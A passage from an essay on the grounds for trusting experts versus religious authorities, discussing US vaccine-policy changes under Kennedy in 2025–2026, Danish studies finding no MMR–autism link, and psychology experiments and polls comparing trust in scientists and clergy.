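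Dissent inside the government became risky. In August 2025 the White House dismissed the CDC's director, Susan Monarez, who testified that Kennedy had told her to approve the committee's recommendations in advance. Kennedy denied it. Several senior CDC scientists resigned. Some of the new advisers felt that the old establishment had also punished dissent. Martin Kulldorff, whom Kennedy appointed in June 2025, had lost his position at Harvard after refusing a COVID-19 vaccine.

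### The CDC's page on autism

In November 2025 the CDC rewrote its web page on vaccines and autism, which had told readers that studies found no link. Officials wrote that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim, because studies had not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause it. They kept the old heading but added an asterisk and a note that the heading remained because of an agreement with Bill Cassidy, a Republican senator and doctor. Kennedy told the New York Times that he had ordered the change. It stunned CDC scientists, according to National Memo's *Kennedy Violates Agreement On CDC Vaccine Guidance, Putting Millions At Risk* (2025), an article highly critical of Kennedy.

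The largest studies are cohort studies, in which researchers follow a group of children and compare those who had a vaccine with those who did not. Much of the best evidence comes from Denmark, where national registers record every child's vaccinations and diagnoses. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues (2002) followed 537,303 Danish children. Those who received the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine were 0.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with autism as those who did not (margin of error 0.68 to 1.24).

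Anders Hviid and colleagues (2019) followed 657,461 children, of whom 6,517 were diagnosed with autism. The relative risk for vaccinated children, compared with unvaccinated children, was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). Parents who already worry about a child may delay the vaccine, which could hide a harm, so the researchers also looked separately at children with autistic siblings or other risk factors and found no increase among them either.

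Kennedy's officials are right that no study can prove a risk is exactly zero, but a large study can show how big it could be. About 1 per cent of the children in Hviid's study had autism. The central estimate is that the vaccine causes no extra cases, and at the top of the margin of error it would raise the autism rate by 2 per cent, or about 2 extra cases in every 10,000 children.

The officials had a better point about other infant vaccines, which researchers have studied less than MMR. In 2012 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government, found too little evidence to decide whether the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough could cause autism. That vaccine contains aluminium salts, which strengthen the immune response. In 2025 Niklas Andersson, Hviid and colleagues compared 1,224,176 Danish children who had received different amounts of aluminium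 from vaccines. Those who received more were no more likely to develop autism or other neurodevelopmental disorders. Kennedy demanded that the journal retract the study, and the journal refused. Few of the children had received no aluminium, so the study is better evidence about the effect of larger doses compared with smaller ones than about the effect of some aluminium compared with none.

The Danish studies share registers and many of the same children, so a flaw in the registers could affect all three. Anjali Jain and colleagues (2015) used different data, the insurance records of 95,727 American children, and also found no link between MMR and autism.

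The rewritten page gave people who trusted the CDC because of its official position a reason to be less sure that vaccines are safe. It gave no such reason to people who trusted the agency because of the research behind its advice, since the Danish results had not changed.

### A shorter childhood schedule

In December 2025 President Trump told the health department to compare the childhood vaccine schedule with those of similar countries. The department examined 20 of them and concluded that the United States was an outlier in how many diseases its schedule covered and how many doses it included. On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut the number of vaccines it recommended for every child from 17 to 11. It advised that the others be given only to high-risk children, or that parents decide with a doctor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *CDC's Updated Childhood Vaccine Schedule* (2026),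 the CDC did not consult the advisory committee or explain why not.

Officials were appealing to the judgement of experts in other countries, and they argued that most of those countries keep vaccination rates high through education and public trust, without mandates. The judgement of foreign experts is often good evidence for a layperson, but a country may leave out a vaccine because the disease is rare there or the cost is high, not because the vaccine is unsafe. A country's total also depends on which vaccines are counted. CIDRAP's *The State of US Vaccine Policy* (2026), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, points out that Switzerland's total rises to 17 if it includes the vaccines on the supplementary schedule. The doctors who challenged the change in court objected that officials had offered no new data against any of the six vaccines they downgraded.

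Trump went further on 10 August 2026 with an executive order, *Delivering Gold Standard Childhood Vaccine Recommendations for Americans* (White House, 2026). He endorsed the list of 11 and called for splitting the MMR vaccine into three single shots once manufacturers supply them. He also wanted children to get each vaccine at a separate visit as far as possible. He told reporters, speaking of the combined shots, that "there could be a possibility they're quite lethal" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Adds Flexibility to Childhood Vaccine Schedule in Attempt to Combat Autism*). Denmark and Germany, two of the countries whose officials the CDC had consulted, both give the combined vaccine.

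Trump did not mention autism in the order, but he repeatedly blamed vaccines for it when he signed. A week later, Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls* that Kennedy's own research programme had missed its deadline and produced no evidence of a link. The White House did not answer their questions about which research the president was relying on.

### What judges and doctors did

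The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical societies had sued in July 2025. On 16 March 2026 Murphy suspended the new schedule, the appointments of 13 committee members and the votes they had taken. He ruled that the government had probably broken the law by bypassing the committee and by filling it with an unbalanced group that included people he called "distinctly unqualified". Murphy is a layperson on vaccines, but he could rule on this without deciding how many a child should have.

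The administration appealed only the ruling on appointments. At the hearing on 6 October, the government's lawyer argued that the order had left the committee unable to work (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). The appeals court's chief judge, David Barron, complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block the appointees.

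In April 2026 the health department renewed the committee's charter without the old requirement that members be experts in using, researching or assessing vaccines. The new list of suitable backgrounds included "recovery from serious vaccine injuries". The department revised the charter again in May. An institution can thus keep its name while both its members and the qualifications for membership change.

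The American Academy of Pediatrics continued to publish its own vaccine schedule. At least 23 states and Washington, DC, said they would follow it instead of the CDC's, according to CIDRAP's *Trump executive order directs CDC to ‘realign’ childhood vaccine recommendations*. Kennedy called the academy's list "corporate-friendly" and warned doctors that they might lose legal protection if they departed from the CDC's. The academy does accept donations from vaccine makers, so its word alone would not settle the matter. The Danish health authorities are a useful check because Denmark pays for both the vaccines and the care of autistic children, so it has good reason to find out whether vaccines cause autism.

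By November 2026 the committee still could not meet, and federal advice had fallen behind. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported on the stoppage shortly after the Food and Drug Administration approved a flu vaccine that tested well in older adults. A past president of the American College of Physicians called the societies' guidance a Band-Aid because they lack the resources to replace the committee. The health department is taking nominations for new members until 31 December 2026.

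### What a layperson could observe

The two governments used very different degrees of force. Nobody went to prison for defending vaccines, and the courts ruled against the health secretary. A layperson in either country could nevertheless have asked the same questions:

| Question | Soviet genetics after August 1948 | US vaccine advice in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Was dissent safe? | No. Biologists lost their posts, and police arrested some. | Only outside the government. Advisers and officials lost their posts, but critics published and sued. |
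| Did bodies in other countries agree? | Only in allied countries. | Not about autism. Many do recommend fewer vaccines than the United States did. |
| Did officials publish reasons and data? | They published reasons, but few controlled trials. | They published reasons for the schedule, but not the data from Kennedy's autism research. |
| Did other bodies at home disagree publicly? | No. | Yes, including most major medical societies and many states. |

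Expert views that contradicted the government were much easier to find in the US. Censors kept most foreign criticism of Lysenko from Soviet readers, whereas an American parent could look up the Danish studies and the pediatricians' schedule in an afternoon. Demetre Daskalakis, one of the scientists who resigned from the CDC, now advises doctors to check its pages against other sources. Someone who does this still trusts experts, even after losing trust in the agency.

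A small chance of political control can do a lot of damage to an office's word. Suppose that honest advisers reach a certain conclusion 95 per cent of the time if it is true and 5 per cent of the time if it is false. Their announcement then multiplies the odds in its favour by 19. Now suppose there is a probability *c* that an official who wants this conclusion will dictate it whatever the evidence. The multiplier becomes

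(0.95 × (1 − *c*) + *c*) ÷ (0.05 × (1 − *c*) + *c*).

| Chance that the official dictates the answer | The odds are multiplied by | Probability, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 19 | 95% |
| 10% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 65% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

A conclusion the official did not want keeps its full multiplier of 19, because nobody would have dictated it. So a listener who suspects Kennedy's department of bias against vaccines should heavily discount its reasons for dropping six of them, but not its continued advice that every child be vaccinated against measles.

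### Offices whose holders claim divine appointment

People trust a health agency because of the work its scientists do. With some religious offices, believers trust the holder because he holds the office, since they think God chooses or guides him. Catholics, for example, believe God guides the pope's most solemn definitions. In 1890 Wilford Woodruff, president of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, told members that God would never permit a president of the Church to lead them astray, and would remove any who tried. A member who believes this does not need to ask whom the president consulted or what evidence he had.

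For such believers, the main danger is that the wrong person occupies the office. In May 1995 the Dalai Lama recognised a six-year-old boy as the reincarnation of the Panchen Lama, one of the most important figures in Tibetan Buddhism. The Chinese authorities took the boy into custody, and he has not appeared in public since. Later that year officials drew another boy's name from a golden urn and installed him instead. Many Tibetans reject him, much as many American doctors reject Kennedy's appointees. But the doctors can support their objections with the appointees' qualifications and studies of vaccines, while outsiders have no way to check which boy is the reincarnation.

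This makes trust in a divinely appointed office harder to shake and the office's errors harder to notice. If a president of the Latter-day Saints taught something false about the afterlife and stayed in office, Woodruff's assurance would lead members to take that as a sign that the teaching was sound. Some religious offices work differently. Under Sistani's conditions, a jurist who stopped obeying religious law would no longer be fit to follow, and his neighbours could notice that he had stopped.

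Some academic bodies come close to having this kind of authority. When members of the International Astronomical Union voted in 2006 that Pluto was not a planet, they settled how astronomers would use the word. This was harmless because they were choosing a definition, which no observation could have proved wrong.

When psychiatrists decide what counts as a mental disorder, they are partly choosing definitions and partly making claims about patients. In 1973 the board of the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders, and the next year the members upheld the decision by 5,854 votes to 3,810. Insurers and courts then relied on the association's list to decide whether gay people were ill, though psychiatrists could never have settled that question by voting.

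For much of the twentieth century, the psychoanalytic institutes that trained Freud's followers required candidates to undergo analysis with a senior analyst whom the institute had approved. That analyst could interpret doubts about the theory as "resistance", a symptom to work through. Approval by those already in office was almost the only evidence that a new analyst was competent. The institutes lost much of their standing after researchers began to compare psychotherapy patients with people who had other treatments or none.

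## Experiments on whether people believe scientists or religious figures

Psychologists and pollsters study whom people believe. Their results can show whether people trust scientists and religious figures on the same basis, which is part of the equal-footing claim, but not who deserves that trust. For example, a poll of Soviet teachers in 1950 might well have found great confidence in Lysenko, whose theory of heredity was false.

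### Nonsense from a physicist and a guru

Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues (2022), in *The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects*, asked 10,195 adults in 24 countries to rate two short passages of nonsense generated by the New Age Bullshit Generator, a website that strings spiritual buzzwords into grammatical sentences. Each participant read one passage attributed to a scientist and the other attributed to a spiritual leader. The scientist, an authority on particle physics, was shown in an old-fashioned suit against a chalkboard of equations, and the spiritual leader, an authority on world religions, in robes against a purple galaxy. The researchers varied which passage and which invented name went with each man, so neither could explain a difference in the ratings.

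The researchers predicted that unreligious people would find the scientist more credible and very religious people the guru, with no difference overall. Instead, participants rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points more credible than the guru's on average, on a scale from 1 to 7, and the scientist scored higher in all 24 countries. The researchers named this the Einstein effect, because people accept E = mc² on Einstein's word without understanding it.

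Religiosity made a difference, though a smaller one than the researchers expected. For each standard deviation of religiosity (a measure of how far people typically differ from the average), the scientist's lead shrank by about 0.21 points. Someone two standard deviations more religious than average would still rate the scientist about 0.28 points higher than the guru, and the lead would disappear only at more than three standard deviations above average. The lead shrank because religious participants thought better of the guru, though they also rated the scientist's nonsense slightly higher than unreligious participants did.

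The failed prediction is public because the researchers registered it before collecting any data. The main result is robust. Participants who see both a scientist and a guru may guess what the experiment is about, but the gap was slightly larger, at 0.83 points, when the researchers counted only the first passage each person read. Comparisons between countries are less reliable because the researchers recruited people differently in each place. The scientist's lead was smallest in Japan, China and India, but the Israeli participants, for example, were students, while the Dutch ones were 58 years old on average.

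### Someone else's religious leader

The main weakness of the experiment is that few participants were judging someone they would go to for religious guidance. The researchers used a guru rather than clergy of any one religion because they wanted the same materials to work for Catholics in Brazil, Muslims in Morocco and Hindus in India. A Moroccan woman who doubts a robed stranger pictured in front of a galaxy may trust her imam completely, and her religion may be the reason she doubts the stranger.

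Earlier experiments, which Hoogeveen and colleagues cite, suggest that it matters a good deal whether the speaker belongs to the listener's own religious group. Christians responded more strongly to a prayer on their behalf when they thought a Christian was saying it. Evangelical Christians were more willing to accept a statement they disagreed with if it came from a leader of their own group. A fairer test would have each participant rate a statement from their own priest or imam and one from their own doctor. It would also have to specify the subject, since a Catholic might trust her priest on what the Church teaches and her doctor on antibiotics.

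The researchers looked for support in an existing survey that had asked 117,191 people in 143 countries how much they trusted scientists and traditional healers. People trusted scientists more in 140 of the countries. But traditional healers are an alternative to doctors rather than clergy, so the survey doesn't compare scientists with clergy. Together, the experiment and the survey show that scientists have more authority than an unfamiliar mystic or a healer almost everywhere, but not whether they have more than a believer's own clergy.

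### Trust in a chalkboard

About 76 per cent of participants rated the scientist's nonsense at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55 per cent for the guru's. This is a problem for the view that people trust scientists for better reasons than they trust gurus. On Hardwig's account, a layperson believes an expert because she has evidence that the expert has carried out the right sort of inquiry. These participants had a job title, a photograph and some equations, and there had been no inquiry. Swindlers can copy all three, as advertisers have long known. Hoogeveen and colleagues mention the cigarette company that boasted that more doctors smoked Camels than any other brand.

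However, the figure of 76 per cent makes people look more gullible than they probably were. The median participant chose the exact midpoint, which may have meant "I can't tell", and participants gained nothing by answering carefully. Real physics also sounds like nonsense to outsiders. Someone who cannot judge a statement, but thinks physicists usually know their subject, is not foolish to give a physicist the benefit of the doubt. Still, she might have wondered why a physicist was using New Age language.

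Participants rated only nonsense, so the experiment does not show how well laypeople can tell when a scientist is making sense. If they mostly cannot, their trust is only as reliable as the arrangements that keep impostors from passing as scientists, such as degrees, journals and professional licences. Those arrangements are much stronger for physicists than for gurus. Anyone can claim to be a guru, but a university that hired a physicist who talked nonsense would soon hear about it from other physicists. Someone who trusts physicists unreflectively may therefore be much more likely to end up with true beliefs than someone who trusts gurus in the same way.

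### Reasons for believing in electrons and in heaven

In 2013 Andrew Shtulman asked American adults to explain their beliefs about things they could not see. Metz, Liquin and Lombrozo (2023) report in *Distinct Profiles for Beliefs About Religion Versus Science* that his participants were more likely to cite evidence or defer to an authority when explaining beliefs about electrons or black holes. They more often justified beliefs about heaven or ghosts by saying that the belief made sense to them or that they wanted it to be true. One person, for example, wanted to believe that loved ones were going to heaven. Participants were also more likely to insist that nothing could change their minds about the supernatural than about scientific subjects.

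Deferring to an authority was one of the typical reasons for believing in black holes, while wishing was one of the typical reasons for believing in heaven. These answers do not fit the common view that people base scientific beliefs on evidence and religious ones on authority. In *Epistemic Similarities Between Students' Scientific and Supernatural Beliefs*, Shtulman stressed how alike the two kinds of belief were.

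Metz and colleagues suspected that such differences might only reflect how sure people were, since most people are surer that electrons exist than that ghosts do. So they asked 118 Americans about one scientific and one religious belief that each person agreed with about equally strongly, such as that the Moon causes tides and that prayer works. The matching was imperfect, since one of their analyses still found a difference in confidence. Participants ticked their reasons on a list, and the researchers calculated what share of the reasons of each kind they had ticked.

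| Kind of reason | Example from the list | Difference in the share ticked |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific | "There is scientific consensus that it is true" | 60 points higher for the scientific belief |
| Intuitive | "My heart tells me it's true" | 47 points higher for the religious belief |
| Religious | "It's in Scripture" | 40 points higher for the religious belief |
| Ethical | "Believing it encourages people to be good" | 17 points higher for the religious belief |
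| Explanatory | "It explains a lot of things really well" | No reliable difference |
| Family, friends and party | "The people I love believe it is true" | No reliable difference |

Most of the scientific and religious reasons on the list are forms of testimony. People who read something in a scientific article and people who hear it from a religious leader are both taking somebody's word for it. Even those who ticked "good scientific evidence" as a reason for their belief about the tides had probably never examined any. So the answers support the weak version of the equal-footing claim, that both kinds of trust rest on testimony.

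These results count against the idea that people hold the two kinds of belief on the same basis, because participants gave additional reasons for religious beliefs, citing the heart and moral benefits. Clifford would not have counted either as evidence. Some believers would answer that what the heart tells them is an awareness of God. The reasons participants ticked cannot settle that dispute, but they show that many religious people do not rely on their clergy as a patient relies on a doctor.

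Participants also said the religious belief mattered more to them personally, by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale. They were more willing to revise the scientific belief, by about 0.6 points.

In another of the three studies, Metz and colleagues asked 371 people how good various reasons were for accepting a claim in science or in religion. Some participants answered for themselves, while others guessed what a scientist and a priest would say. On a four-point scale, those who answered for themselves rated religious reasons 0.64 points higher for religious claims than for scientific ones. Those who were guessing expected a priest to rate religious reasons 2.29 points higher than a scientist would. People therefore mixed scientific and religious reasons much more than they thought scientists and priests would.

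The last study suggests that the subject of a belief matters less than the role it plays in a person's life. Each participant chose the statement they believed most strongly from each of three lists, one of which covered publicly disputed scientific topics. Forty-one people chose a statement that contradicts the scientific consensus, such as that vaccines can cause autism. Compared with people who agreed with the consensus, they gave more weight to religious reasons and less to scientific ones, and they were about one point less willing to revise their view on a seven-point scale. People who denied a religious claim, for instance by choosing "There is no God", relied less on intuition and family than believers did and were more open to changing their minds. The group of 41 is small, but the pattern agrees with Midgley's observation that blind faith is not confined to religion.

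### Unknowns and mysteries

Davoodi and Lombrozo (2022), in *Varieties of Ignorance*, studied how people talk about what they don't know. They asked 506 Americans to name a scientific and a religious belief that they held without knowing much about how or why it was true, for example that humans evolved from earlier primates or that God answers prayers. Participants then chose the best reply to someone who asked how and why the belief was true. They typically chose "It's unknown to me" for scientific beliefs and "It's a mystery" for religious ones.

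The two replies imply different things about experts. Someone who says she doesn't know what causes the tides leaves room for an astronomer who does, while someone who says it is a mystery how God answers prayers implies that her pastor doesn't know either. She may still accept on her pastor's word that God answers them, but she is not treating the pastor as someone who understands how and could explain it to her if she had the training.

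In related experiments, people also cared less about solving religious puzzles than scientific ones. Metz and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which participants thought that "Why does the moon cause tides?" called for an explanation more than "Why did Jesus turn water into wine?" did, partly because they thought humans could not or should not explain the miracle. In a later study, participants judged a character who looked for more evidence about a religious claim to be less committed to religion than one who did not. People seem to think of religious commitment much as Buchak thinks of faith, as a willingness to go on without further evidence.

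Some believers even prefer a claim that nobody can test. Davoodi and Lombrozo cite an experiment in which religious people reported stronger conviction after reading that nobody could ever prove or disprove God's existence than after reading that somebody eventually would. Such a belief can unite a community or comfort a mourner, but the people who hold it give up one of the main ways to discover that they are wrong.

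Most of these participants were Americans, and many were Christians, so the results may not hold elsewhere. Metz and colleagues say this about their field as a whole. Sistani, for example, tells Shia Muslims to reach the fundamentals of their religion through their own insight, so he is unlikely to think less of a believer for looking into them.

### How children learn about germs and God

Most children learn about both germs and God from adults. In 2006 the psychologist Paul Harris and four colleagues asked children aged four to eight whether various things existed. The children generally said that both invisible things studied by scientists, such as germs, and special beings, such as God, existed, but they were more confident about things like germs. According to Metz and colleagues, later studies consistently found the same difference, even in very religious communities. Telli Davoodi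 led one of these studies in Iran.

Harris has suggested that children pick up the difference in confidence from the way adults speak. A mother who tells her son to wash the germs off his hands takes it for granted that germs exist, whereas one who says "I believe in God" hints that other people don't. According to Metz and colleagues, researchers who searched a large collection of American English found that people used "believe" far more often than "think" when the topic was religious. Another possible explanation is that children hear more disagreement about God than about germs. But they should hear little of it in a very religious society, and the difference in confidence appears there too.

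Children also watch whether adults act on what they say. In *The longitudinal associations of material security and belief in God*, a study of young Americans, the more often parents took part in religious rituals, the more likely their children were to believe in God. On one theory, children treat costly behaviour as a sign that a person means what she says. If so, they are checking their parents' sincerity, which is sensible but covers only part of what Clifford required. A mother who gets up early every Sunday to pray gives good evidence that she believes in God, but not that she is in a position to know. (The researchers urge caution about the result, and parents who pray often probably also talk about God more.)

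Fong, Meighan and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning of scientific and religious views*, asked 297 adults in Australia and Malaysia whether their parents had influenced their beliefs. About 55 per cent in each country said their parents had influenced their views on science. For religion, the figure was 65 per cent in Australia and 85 per cent in Malaysia, where most of the participants were Muslims. The researchers also asked how the parents would react if their child came to disagree with them. Parents seem to treat disagreement about religion differently from disagreement about science, at least in some countries.

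| Parents would try to correct or would reject a different view | On science | On religion |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 19% | 28% |
| Malaysia | 21% | 66% |

The Australians were psychology students and the Malaysians had answered a social media advertisement, so neither group represents its country. If the Malaysian figures are typical, though, they affect how much the agreement between parents and children is worth as evidence. Under Goldman's condition, a child's agreement counts as evidence only if she would have been less likely to agree had the belief been false. A daughter whose parents would discuss her doubts about a scientific claim meets that condition better than one whose parents would reject her doubts about God. An earlier study found a similar contrast between societies. Iranian parents more often said they would steer their children back, while Chinese and American parents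 more often said they would accept the difference.

### Surveys of scientists and clergy

Hoogeveen and colleagues finished collecting their data in November 2019, a few months before the pandemic changed how many people saw scientists. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". These are the shares who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount", from the results that the Pew Research Center (2026) published in January:

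| | Spring 2016 | April 2020 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists | 76% | 87% | 77% |
| Religious leaders | 52% | 63% | 57% |

Scientists have led clergy by 20 points or more in each poll. But confidence in both groups has fallen since the start of the pandemic, and Pew found the same fall for soldiers, journalists and everyone else it asked about. These polls therefore partly measure a general mood, since it is unlikely that scientists, clergy and police officers all became less trustworthy at once.

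The average also hides a political split. Pew's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* reports that in October 2025, 90 per cent of Democrats but only 65 per cent of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. Republican confidence fell by 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021, while Democratic confidence hardly changed. Both groups lived through the same pandemic, so at least one probably misjudged how scientists behaved, but a poll cannot show which.

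Gallup asks instead about honesty and ethical standards. According to Good Faith Media's *Survey Finds Americans' Trust in Clergy Is at an All-Time Low* (2026), 27 per cent of Americans rated the clergy high or very high in December 2025, and 48 per cent rated them average. Before 1999, clergy were usually among the most highly rated professions. Gallup's *Nurses Continue to Lead in Honesty and Ethics Ratings* puts medical doctors at 57 per cent, 20 points below their pandemic peak. The writer Aaron Earls notes that confidence in churches as institutions recovered a little, from 31 per cent in 2022 to 36 per cent in 2025. Americans may be losing trust in clergy while regaining some confidence in churches.

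Neither pollster asked whether scientists or clergy are usually right. A person can think her bishop honest and devoted to the public good but mistaken about purgatory. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) came closer by measuring views of scientists' competence and character separately. Its researchers surveyed 71,922 people between November 2022 and August 2023. About 78 per cent thought scientists qualified to do important research, but only 57 per cent thought most of them honest, and 42 per cent thought scientists pay attention to other people's views. Overall trust averaged 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and it was not low in any country.

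Cologna and colleagues add that trust in scientists is not always warranted. They cite experiments on non-white people that disregarded ethical rules and have made some communities reluctant to take part in research. People with good reason to be wary lower average trust, while people who would believe anyone who seems to be a scientist raise it.

Cologna and colleagues found that university graduates trust scientists only very slightly more than other people do, and that in most countries there was little or no difference. If people trusted scientists mainly because they understood the work, the difference should be much larger. The finding fits Hardwig's account of how laypeople rely on experts.

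Across the 68 countries, religious people trusted scientists slightly more than other people did, although the pattern varied by country. The link between religiosity and trust was positive in Türkiye, Bangladesh and Malaysia, for example. Most of the Muslims Pew interviewed saw no conflict between science and their religion, because they thought the Quran already contained many scientific principles. For some of them, trust in scientists may rest partly on trust in scripture. If so, losing their faith would remove one of their reasons for believing scientists, though they would still have the reasons that everyone else has.
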